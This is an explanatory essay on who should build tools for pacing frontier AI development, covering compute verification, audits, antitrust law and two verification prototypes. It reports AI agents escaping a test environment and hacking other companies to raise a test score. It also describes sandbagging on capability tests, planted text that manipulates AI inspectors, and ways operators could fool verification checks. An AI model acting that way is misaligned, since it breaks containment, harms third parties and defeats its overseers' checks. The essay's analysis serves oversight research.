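# Should governments help build the tools for pacing AI development, or leave the work to companies and non-profits?

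## What are AI pacing tools, and which parts of building them could a government do?

AI pacing tools are devices, programs, measurements and procedures for deliberately slowing AI development, or for checking that others are keeping to an agreed slowdown. Most are still proposals or early prototypes. They became a political subject on 28 July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models) published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its only request is that the US government "support" work between countries on the technical and institutional means of pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted to be able to slow development later if necessary, but did not call for a slowdown now.

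A copy of the signatory list saved on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324. Many senior people signed, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a tally from the first evening of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, which give only a rough comparison, that was nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

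OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic said its research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government", a larger role for the government than "support", the word the employees used.

The statement does not define pacing, list any tools, or specify who should build them or decide to use them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, called the term vague in an August 2026 report and proposed its own reading, in which the riskiest kinds of automated research have thresholds and a company that crosses one moves its computing power and staff towards safety work or wider use of existing models. Under this scheme, capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a group of forecasters took pacing to mean moderating when AI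 systems above a given capability level appear, and listed a temporary pause as the first option. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. All three readings involve a deliberate limit on how fast frontier AI capabilities advance. They differ on how tight the limit should be, which affects the tools needed, because an auditor can confirm a full stop with much cruder instruments than a reduced speed.

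### Why the signatories want the option

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, training and testing new AI systems themselves. The signatories worry about a loop in which each model helps to build a better successor faster than people can test and understand the results. IFP found the trend towards automation well supported. The length of software task that models could complete was doubling about every seven months. In one Anthropic experiment on an open safety problem, models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar five to seven days. In August it was less clear whether automation had already sped up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a steeper trend, but those of the research organisation Epoch AI did not. A month later Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer,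 mainly because of its growing role in building the next generation.

This worry leads to calls for tools because a company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. To avoid that, each needs to be able to see that the others are slowing too.

The immediate prompt for the statement was an incident that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, on 21 July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company's AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

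### The main kinds of tool

Most proposals start from compute, the computing power that AI companies use, because it comes from specialised chips that sit in large buildings and that an outsider can count. Its two main uses are training, which produces a new model, and inference, which runs an existing one, for instance to answer customers.

The simplest instrument is a power meter on the data centre. Training runs keep thousands of chips working in step, so their power draw rises and falls in large peaks, while inference tends to draw less power and more evenly. A meter can therefore indicate the type of work without exposing any of the data. IFP judges from early evidence that telling the two apart may be trivial when nobody is hiding anything. We don't yet know whether the method would still work if an operator made training look like inference or tampered with the meter. Other designs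 record network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one that produces raw evidence of compute use for later checks.

Functions inside the chips could give more detail. Modern AI chips can already produce a secure report on some properties of the code they run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches how this might develop into a certificate for each job. The operator would declare whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the model and data will sit, and the hardware would back the declaration. The certificate would be good evidence about a chip that hasn't been tampered with, but an altered chip could exchange data without logging it, and an altered processor beside an intact chip could feed it unlogged instructions. Some researchers would go further and attach a tamper-proof security processor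 to every AI chip, a design they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee.

An auditor can also re-run a small random sample of the logged computations to check that the results match the log. IFP likens this to a tax audit, where the chance of an inspection deters false returns. Re-running can't detect work that the operator never logged.

AI inspectors are meant to solve a different problem, confidentiality. Both sides would agree on an AI system, let it read the sensitive records, allow it to give only a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then wipe its memory. The inspector itself is the weak point, because the inspected party might plant text in its records that manipulates the model into reporting no breach. IFP expects a constant contest between such attacks and the defenses against them.

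Capability measurement concerns the models instead of the machines. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and a lower figure means better prediction. Companies would adopt common limits and not cross each one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, publishing the company's own perplexity curve and noting drawbacks, including that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The gains it misses seem large. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity,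 open weight models improve*, estimated that openly downloadable models of constant perplexity still gained capability 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a perplexity cap could slow progress by about half at most. Companies might also train a model to underperform on the test, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested task.

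The last group consists of rules on how a company divides its compute. The AI Futures Project suggests that at least 70% should serve outside customers and at least 25% should go to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, the company would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share, so its competitors would also get any capability gains. Setting the customer share at 100% would amount to a pause. Companies can provide allocation figures, as Anthropic did in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But these figures only measure how much compute goes to each use, and a more efficient training method can produce a stronger model from the same 5%.

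A related rule makes developers wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if kept up throughout.

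### From a rule to a check

Suppose two parties agree on the rule "this data centre only serves existing models and trains no new ones". IFP lists almost the same rule as a possible test case for a verification contest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the basic method for checking compliance, called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, auditors verify the register, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to have broken the rule.

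For example, a hypothetical data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the agreement defines a violation as 5 million chip-hours or more of training. The operator logs 68 million chip-hours as inference, and the other 4 million have no verified explanation. Even if all 4 million were spent on training, the operator would have to hide at least 1 million more among the hours logged as inference to reach 5 million.

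Auditors now draw chip-hours at random from the log and re-run the work. If one logged hour in 68 is false, the chance that *n* draws include at least one false entry is 1 − (67/68)ⁿ. About 200 draws give a 95% chance of catching the cheat, and about 310 give 99%. If the operator had explained all but 1 million hours, the cheat would need to falsify 4 million, and about 50 draws would give a 95% chance. Good record-keeping therefore reduces the number of draws auditors need. Power meters provide further evidence, since a large training run ought to show up as synchronised peaks in power use.

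The arithmetic holds only if re-running a false entry always exposes it. But an operator could do genuine inference in half the time it logs and spend the rest on training. The re-run outputs would match, so auditors must also know how long each job should take. Doctored hardware could defeat the log altogether, and auditing one building would not detect work in a second building that nobody declared.

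The rule's wording also leaves a loophole. In reinforcement learning, a model makes huge numbers of attempts at a task, and producing those attempts is inference. A data centre could therefore obey the rule while generating training data for a new model elsewhere. To close the same loophole in its own scheme, the AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customers' data. A power meter cannot check compliance with such a ban, so someone has to inspect the company itself.

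### How much of this exists, and how much is necessary

IFP reports that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and it calls that count optimistic. None of the technologies it reviews is mature, and most of the promising ones don't have working prototypes yet. The cost of equipment is part of the obstacle. A single up-to-date AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building and breaking prototypes perhaps tens of millions.

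*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a slowdown doesn't have to wait for these tools. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access to laboratories and data centres and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. The companies already keep most of these records. Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute, question the staff, and use AI systems to search the rest. They could also confirm that engineers had converted a data centre so that it can only run inference. To find hidden projects, the two governments would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the compute that each side had declared, then check satellite images and electricity use.

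The drawback is that a rival state's inspectors would be free to read trade secrets. The commentary argues that these secrets already leak through staff who change jobs, espionage and hacking. That is true up to a point, but a government may tolerate theft it cannot prevent and still refuse to give inspectors access. The commentary's precedent, American and Russian inspectors counting warheads at each other's bases, exposed less, because an inspector can count a warhead without learning how to build one.

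The case for relying on low-tech methods is much stronger within one country. The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require its own companies to pace development today with "essentially no further preparation", relying on auditors inside the companies, whistleblowers and heavy penalties. IFP also thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible through the threat of legal action. Both expect that an international agreement reached now would need blunt measures, such as mass inspections or switching off most of the chips. The premise that the world lacks the tools is therefore too strong for a slowdown in the United States alone. It holds better for an international slowdown that keeps ordinary AI services running and protects company secrets, which is the purpose for which it matters most who builds the tools.

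### Eight things a government could do

"Government involvement" covers at least eight jobs, and each gives the government a different kind of influence over the result.

| Role | What it involves | What it lets the government influence |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | Grants, prizes, test hardware | Which approaches researchers try |
| Convening | Getting rival companies, chipmakers and other governments to work together | Who takes part |
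| Stating requirements | Specifying what a tool must prove, how reliably and by when | What counts as good enough |
| Designing and building | Drawing the circuits, writing the code, making the devices | The contents of the tool, including any hidden feature |
| Attacking the design | Employing a red team, people who try to break the tool before an enemy does | Which weaknesses come to light, and who learns of them |
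| Certifying | Testing the finished tool and vouching for it | Which tools other parties accept |
| Holding the keys | Guarding the secret codes that authenticate a device's reports or unlock its functions | Whose reports count as genuine, and in some designs whether a chip runs |
| Deciding on use | Ordering a slowdown, and ending it | The pace of AI development itself |

Several signatories already divide the work between companies and governments. In a comment added to the statement, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said companies should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wants democratic processes rather than individual companies to settle the pace of progress. The two views are compatible, since companies could design the mechanisms and elected governments could control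 their use. Amodei's plan divides the work differently. Independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would do the checking inside each company, and governments would require companies to let them in. Under IFP's proposal for an AI Verification Consortium, a government body would co-lead the consortium, philanthropists would pay for prizes, and intelligence services would attack the prototypes.

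Objections to a government role apply to some of these jobs more than others. Someone who fears a hidden feature in the device has reason to keep a government away from the design and the keys, but much less reason to refuse its money. Delay is more likely to come from a slow process for agreeing on requirements or certifying the device, whoever builds it. The jobs affect one another, since a funder can attach requirements to its grants and a red team has to see the design to attack it. But a government can pay for a power meter without building it, or build one without having the authority to order a slowdown.

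## Why might a government be needed?

Most arguments for a government role start from the race between AI companies. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that everyone needs more time but nobody is willing to stop alone. Economists call this a collective action problem, because the companies would all gain if they all held back, but each gains by continuing. A pacing tool solves part of this problem, as an example with invented numbers shows.

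### Detection and penalties

Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and higher payoffs are better.

| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 points by slowing too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A gets one more point by racing either way, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would each get if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios has applied to the AI race.

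Suppose a tool detects racing with probability p, and any company it catches faces a penalty F. Racing against a rival who slows is then worth 4 − pF on average. Slowing is worth 3, so it is the better reply when pF exceeds 1. At a detection rate of 90%, a penalty of just over 1.1 is enough. At 50% it has to exceed 2, and at 10% it has to exceed 10. A better tool allows a milder penalty, but even perfect detection fails if the penalty is too small. With F at 0.5, for example, racing is still worth 3.5. If the tool also falsely accuses honest companies with probability q, the required penalty rises, because the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1.

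A non-profit or a chipmaker could do the monitoring needed to catch companies that exceed agreed limits on AI development. The penalty usually has to come from a law, through fines or the loss of a licence, or from a binding contract, under which each company might deposit money and forfeit it if caught.

Rivals can also punish each other directly. If B catches A racing, B can go back to racing, and A then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Let p be the chance that B's tool catches A cheating, and d the chance that another round follows, so there are d/(1 − d) later rounds on average. The threat deters A when the expected loss, 2p × d/(1 − d), exceeds the one point that A gains by cheating. At d = 0.9, a tool that catches 6% of cheats is enough. At d = 0.5, it has to catch more than half of them, and at d = 1/3 or below, even perfect detection is not enough.

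Companies that expect to compete for years could therefore enforce a slowdown themselves, even with a mediocre private tool. But the signatories fear that automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one before anybody can respond. The more likely that is, the stronger the case for a penalty set in law beforehand.

US law can't reach a laboratory in China, though, and no court has authority over both governments. The penalty for a country that breaks an agreement has to be sanctions, tighter export controls or a return to racing. People disagree about whether the race among American companies or the race with China matters more. Alex Zhao of OpenAI, also commenting on the statement, thought coordination among American companies was feasible and saw an arms race with China as the larger threat. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*,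 thinks the American companies are trapped in a race mainly with each other and to a lesser extent with China. Either way, the argument supports having governments order a slowdown and punish breaches, but it doesn't settle who should design the tools for measuring compliance.

### Antitrust law

In the United States, it may be illegal for AI companies to use a contract with penalties as a private substitute for a law. Hua and Belfield (2021) noted early on, in *AI & Antitrust*, that cooperation between AI companies can make their systems safer, but competition law exists to protect the rivalry between them.

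Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause has exactly this form, since competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products.

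The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause at every company developing similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is low, because a Section 1 violation requires an agreement. A formal pact between the companies carries the highest risk. The risk falls between the two if each company signs its own contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses. This is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

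Verification, duties to notify and penalties for cheating make a pause hold, but they are also good evidence that an agreement exists and of what its terms are. Companies that use private contracts to raise the chance of detecting cheating and the penalty for it also increase their legal exposure.

Safety may not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act rests on the judgement that competition gives better results. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. A company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state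 attorneys general. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, finds that self-regulation through a professional body's ethical code could arguably be judged under the rule of reason, but doesn't predict that this argument would win in court.

The first lawsuit came on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for industry-wide cooperation on slowing down and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Four paying subscribers sued the companies on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. The complaint also cites the employees' July statement as a sign that coordination had begun months earlier, although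 that statement asked the government only for tools.

Legal uncertainty seems to have already limited much smaller forms of cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only publicly released models, and suggests that antitrust concerns may constrain work on unreleased ones. It also cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully tell each other about rivals copying their models. Two signatories of the July statement, Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, named antitrust among the obstacles to coordination.

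Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, and said officials wouldn't need to join them. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting. Some senators tried to write an antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

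The companies' motives are in dispute. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and an antitrust shield together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). It is also disputed whether an exemption is necessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put that question to a panel, and one of the two positions offered was that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation.

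One form of official clearance would be guidance from the FTC and the Justice Department on when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Felstead thinks this would help, and the two agencies have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. But guidance wouldn't stop a state attorney general, or subscribers like those in California, from suing.

A safe harbour written into a statute would protect companies more, depending on its wording. One bill would let companies share information on the copying of their models, but IFP argues that the current draft gives them a defence they could probably raise only after a long and expensive exchange of documents. IFP wants the bill to require courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over such sharing.

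The most complete solution is a law that requires companies to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies wouldn't be conspiring if they stopped because the law required it, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Felstead considers such a law the least likely option in the near term.

The antitrust argument shows that companies may need permission to agree on a slowdown, or an order to carry one out. It applies much less to building the tools. Engineers from rival companies can design a power meter together without restricting anyone's output, as long as they don't discuss their product plans. A cautious lawyer might still hesitate now that the July statement appears in a complaint, and an official invitation to the meeting would help reassure them.

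### "You could just stop"

Since the law leaves each company free to slow down alone, many critics of the July statement think the signatories should do so without involving the government. This was the most common theme in the negative responses, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, mocked the statement as a plea for the government to stop its signatories' own work. The newsletter partly agreed, noting that co-founders and chief scientists have the standing to propose a date, a first draft of criteria or a coalition.

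The companies' promises strengthen the objection. In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that each had promised to halt or pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. None of the passages Sanders quotes makes that promise depend on what competitors do. Companies can evidently also stop for a while. OpenAI paused training after the July break-in, and Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing again after another escape.

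However, these were responses to a company's own accidents, not lasting slowdowns. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no laboratory paused. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a company pausing alone would mostly change who is in the lead.

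In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that the danger is now so great that nobody at a frontier company can rationally continue capabilities research, and that each one that stops makes it easier for the next to do so.

To include this in the example above, let D be the harm a company expects to suffer from its own racing, on top of the danger from its rivals. Racing is then worth 4 − D against a rival who slows and 1 − D against a rival who races. Once D exceeds 1, slowing is better in both cases, even with no detector or penalty, so D has the same effect as pF.

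Irving's logic holds, but his conclusion depends, as he says, on how dangerous the situation is, and companies won't agree on D. Felstead observes that each may believe it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should carry on. The company with the lowest estimate will keep racing, and it won't consider the harm it might do to everyone else unless a law makes it. Irving ranks industry coordination above stopping alone, federal law above that and treaties highest, but warns that they might take years. Mowshowitz didn't yet agree that companies should stop unilaterally, though he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

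The objection is more persuasive about building tools than about slowing development. A company that stops training falls behind its rivals, but a company loses very little by letting outsiders test a power meter in its data centre or by paying for a prototype. Competitive pressure explains why companies don't slow down alone, but it does little to excuse their failure to build the tools.

### Who would pay?

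The lack of an obvious customer better explains the shortage of tools. IFP thinks that verification is too far from commercial use for industry to develop on its own, and that the hardware it requires is too expensive for a single university laboratory.

Verification has features of a public good. Once a reliable method exists, every company and country benefits from it, including those that paid nothing, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Suppose a test cluster costs $40 million and is worth $15 million to each of five companies. Together they value it at $75 million, but none would buy it alone. A government can buy it with tax money. The five companies could also pay $8 million each, or a foundation could pay for all of it.

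So somebody has to organise the payment. Cost is mainly an obstacle for universities and start-ups, since the sums are small for companies that invest tens of billions of dollars in AI. IFP qualifies its claim accordingly, saying that industry can't solve the problem without some coordinating body, and that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic research, should spend its limited funds elsewhere if new philanthropic money fills the gap. Until then, IFP wants the NSF to pay for the underlying science, possibly from $1.5 billion that the agency has already allocated to a new type of research organisation over the next decade. It wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to pay for complete prototypes, as DARPA's predecessor did for nuclear test monitoring in Project Vela.

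A government could also create demand that the market lacks by requiring these tools. For example, IFP supports a bill that would require AI chips to verify their location, to prevent smuggling. If chips can't be legally exported without this function, chipmakers have a commercial reason to develop it, and the government doesn't have to fund the research.

Another argument is that the government should do some research itself. About 45% of the US federal research budget goes to work inside government agencies, national laboratories and other government-funded centres. Traficonte argues in *Government Research* (2025) that such laboratories are better suited than grants and patents to risky projects that need massive scale, many disciplines and long-term funding. One example is the Vaccine Research Center at the National Institutes of Health. In January 2020 its staff identified the part of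 the coronavirus that a vaccine should target and combined this with mRNA technology from Moderna, a private company. Francis Collins, the institutes' former director, told Traficonte that such a group would be hard to sustain on grants.

AI verification matches parts of this description. It combines chip design, cryptography, machine learning and arms control, brings in no early revenue, and may fail. It matches less well on scale, since tens of millions of dollars is little compared with the cost of the Apollo programme, another of Traficonte's examples. The US government also lacks the technical knowledge, according to IFP, and would have to get it by working with AI companies, chip designers and others.

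The vaccine researchers could move quickly in 2020 because the government had set up their centre in the 1990s to work on HIV and had funded it ever since. A new verification laboratory would have no such head start. It would also begin amid the deep cuts to federal science that Traficonte describes under the second Trump administration, which included thousands of dismissals. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was among the agencies that lost staff, and IFP lists its laboratories among the advantages of basing CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, in the Department of Commerce.

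Traficonte's other argument, that in-house research builds the state's own competence, seems stronger here. Officials who have never worked on a verification device will struggle to judge one that a contractor offers them. That is a good reason to keep a research team inside CAISI, which could certify tools that others design.

### The Institute for Progress's three reasons

IFP accepts that its proposed verification consortium could be a purely philanthropic project, but it expects US government involvement to be crucial, for three reasons.

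The government may be the only party that can get the leading AI companies to collaborate closely. The companies already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, and in September their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals within a day. Verification would require more of them, such as donating expensive hardware and letting outsiders tamper with it. A government convener could make that easier, especially for companies worried about antitrust suits. But IFP says only that government leadership "may" be necessary, and nobody has yet shown that a well-funded private convener would fail.

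The second reason is that the government can tell the builders what an international agreement would have to verify. This depends on the agreement, as IFP's mock agreements show. One is much like the inference-only rule that random audits could help to check. Another would permit reinforcement learning only if its purpose is to make a model safer, and IFP suspects that nobody could verify this even in principle. Without guidance, a private team could spend years building a tool for a rule that no negotiator wants.

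This seems to me the best of the three arguments, but it assumes a government that knows what it wants. Fortune reported that President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". IFP suggests using the US–China dialogue on AI risks to discuss which verification technologies each side would use. Until such talks produce a list, private builders can only guess what will be needed, so they would do best to work on parts that many different agreements could use, such as meters and secure logs.

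IFP's last reason is that early government participation would build confidence that the technology is viable, though it concedes in a footnote that foreign governments might then trust the technology less. Officials could build that confidence by helping to set the tests and publishing the results, without designing the technology.

### What only states have

Checks at declared data centres can't catch work at a secret one, and a company or country that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If meters catch 90% of violations at declared sites but the chance of finding a secret site is 20%, the penalty has to exceed 5 times the gain from cheating rather than 1.1 times, and better meters wouldn't reduce the penalty needed.

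IFP therefore wants US intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and what they use it for. The methods would include intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain. IFP compares this to how the agencies track nuclear material in support of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also expects governments to rely heavily on intelligence if they strike a deal before the more precise tools are ready.

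Private organisations could do some of this monitoring. Chipmakers know their customers, and anyone can buy satellite pictures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for hidden buildings, because a covert data centre may be hard to detect, while only a few companies make advanced chips. Developers can also make each building less conspicuous by spreading one training run over many smaller sites. But sales records are less useful once smugglers or cloud providers come between the chipmaker and the user. For instance, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on American chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A non-profit can't legally tap communications or recruit agents to check such a claim.

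States also employ the most capable attackers. Under a treaty, the party trying to defeat a device could be a foreign intelligence service with years to prepare, and today's AI chips may not be secure against such an opponent. IFP proposes contests in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements without being caught, but thinks these contests will almost certainly fall short of what a top intelligence service could do. Some attacks, such as blackmailing an employee or altering the hardware before delivery, wouldn't show up in a contest.

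This is a strong argument for having government specialists attack the prototypes, but not for having them build the device. If the same agency did both, it would be testing its own work, and the other parties would have no evidence beyond its word that the attack was serious.

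## How far can companies and non-profits get on their own?

John Schulman wants AI companies to start designing pacing mechanisms "even before the [US government] gets involved". They don't need a new law to do this design work, because the antitrust risk comes mostly from agreeing to slow down. He wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed it partly to create common knowledge about the possible need for coordination, so that everyone in the industry knows that everyone else sees it too.

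The companies' main advantage is access. A frontier company can attach a prototype to its own data centre without asking anyone. Its engineers know which logs already exist, what network traffic a training run produces, and how they could fake the records. A government would first have to negotiate access or pass a law.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes a broader case for private standards, the voluntary specifications that companies, researchers and civil society groups agree on in open standards bodies. The people closest to the technology help write these standards and can revise them quickly. Competing standards allow several experiments at once, and a standard can cross borders more easily than a statute. Mueller and Yoo compare private standards with regulation by governments as they exist, not by an ideal regulator. They concede that private standards bind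 nobody and that industry can capture the process.

Verification research developed in roughly this way. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* traces the field to a 2020 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google, universities and think tanks. There are now several competing designs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes one that avoids any chip that both sides have to trust. This design records network traffic, re-runs random samples in a sealed-off facility, and keeps the security-critical parts small and simple. The start-up Lucid Computing relies more on the security functions inside the servers. The network-based design would still work if someone found a flaw in those functions.

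Tools that prove which AI model is running also have a commercial use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that they would help AI companies by exposing tampering by insiders. Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype. A pacing agreement could use the same tools to check that a company is running the model that outsiders tested.

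### Re-running the work at Amodo

Amodo Design, an engineering company, is building a pilot verification system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, record what enters and leaves the rack so that a verifier can re-run a sample of the rack's computations.

The two sets of results are hard to compare because AI chips don't reproduce them exactly. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last decimal places, and that tiny difference can make a language model choose another word. Amodo uses a method from *DiFR* (2025) to distinguish this harmless noise from cheating. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, then uses a random number to choose one. If the verifier repeats the run with the same random numbers, almost all of an honest operator's tokens will match, but more will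 differ if the operator used a different model.

In tests, the method needed only 300 tokens, about 225 English words, to tell a full model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per number. It scored above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This blocks one way to cheat, in which an operator records that it ran the full model, serves customers the compressed copy, and uses the saved computing power for secret training. The method doesn't help against an operator who overstates running times. The code is public and works with vLLM, a common program for running models, so other researchers can look for flaws.

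Network records also don't show what is in a rack's memory, where an operator could keep a half-trained model between jobs. One remedy is to make the operator wipe the memory and prove it. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a procedure for this. The verifier sends a short random seed, and the machine has to compute enough data from it to fill all its memory. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. If the memory still held something else, it wouldn't have room for all the values, and the machine would have to recompute the missing ones. Amodo arranged the data so that recomputing a value takes at least 65,536 steps, while the main processor in its tests could perform only about 40,900 in a millisecond.

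The wipe itself is slow. Scaling up from measurements on its H200 machine, Amodo estimates that wiping one server unit of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and about 24 hours with them. A test disk advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged only about 160 by the time it was full. If a data centre wiped each unit once a week, wiping would take up less than half a percent of the unit's working time without the disks, but a seventh with them. Amodo plans to look into partial wipes and into data centres that keep the disks away from the chips.

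### Attacking the system at Lucid

Amodo's experiments test whether the methods work, while Lucid Computing wants to find out whether a complete system survives an attack. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test site inside a government-funded research institute, with two servers that each hold eight Nvidia H100 chips. The system has to check claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them, and which model is loaded on them.

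A security module in each server starts before the main computer, checks its built-in software and signs the power readings. A special network card measures and limits the traffic. Another machine compares these signals with the operator's signed description of the job and issues a receipt without keeping the traffic.

The institute's red team then tries to defeat the system. It writes its own test plan, which Lucid doesn't see beforehand. The two sides agree on the rules for publication before testing starts, so that Lucid can't hide a failure. The planned attacks include replacing the built-in software, forging hardware certificates, faking power readings, hiding network traffic and physically tampering with the machines. The project will take 18 months and has just started, so there are no attack results yet.

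Lucid's targets indicate how far the technology still has to go. One is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of at most 10%. In the hypothetical data centre with 100,000 chips, a 10% error would leave up to 7.2 million of the month's 72 million chip-hours in doubt, which is more than the 5 million that would break the rule. The auditors would therefore need other evidence too. Lucid says that nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, that its system can't check undeclared computers, and that the result won't be "a treaty-grade verification stack".

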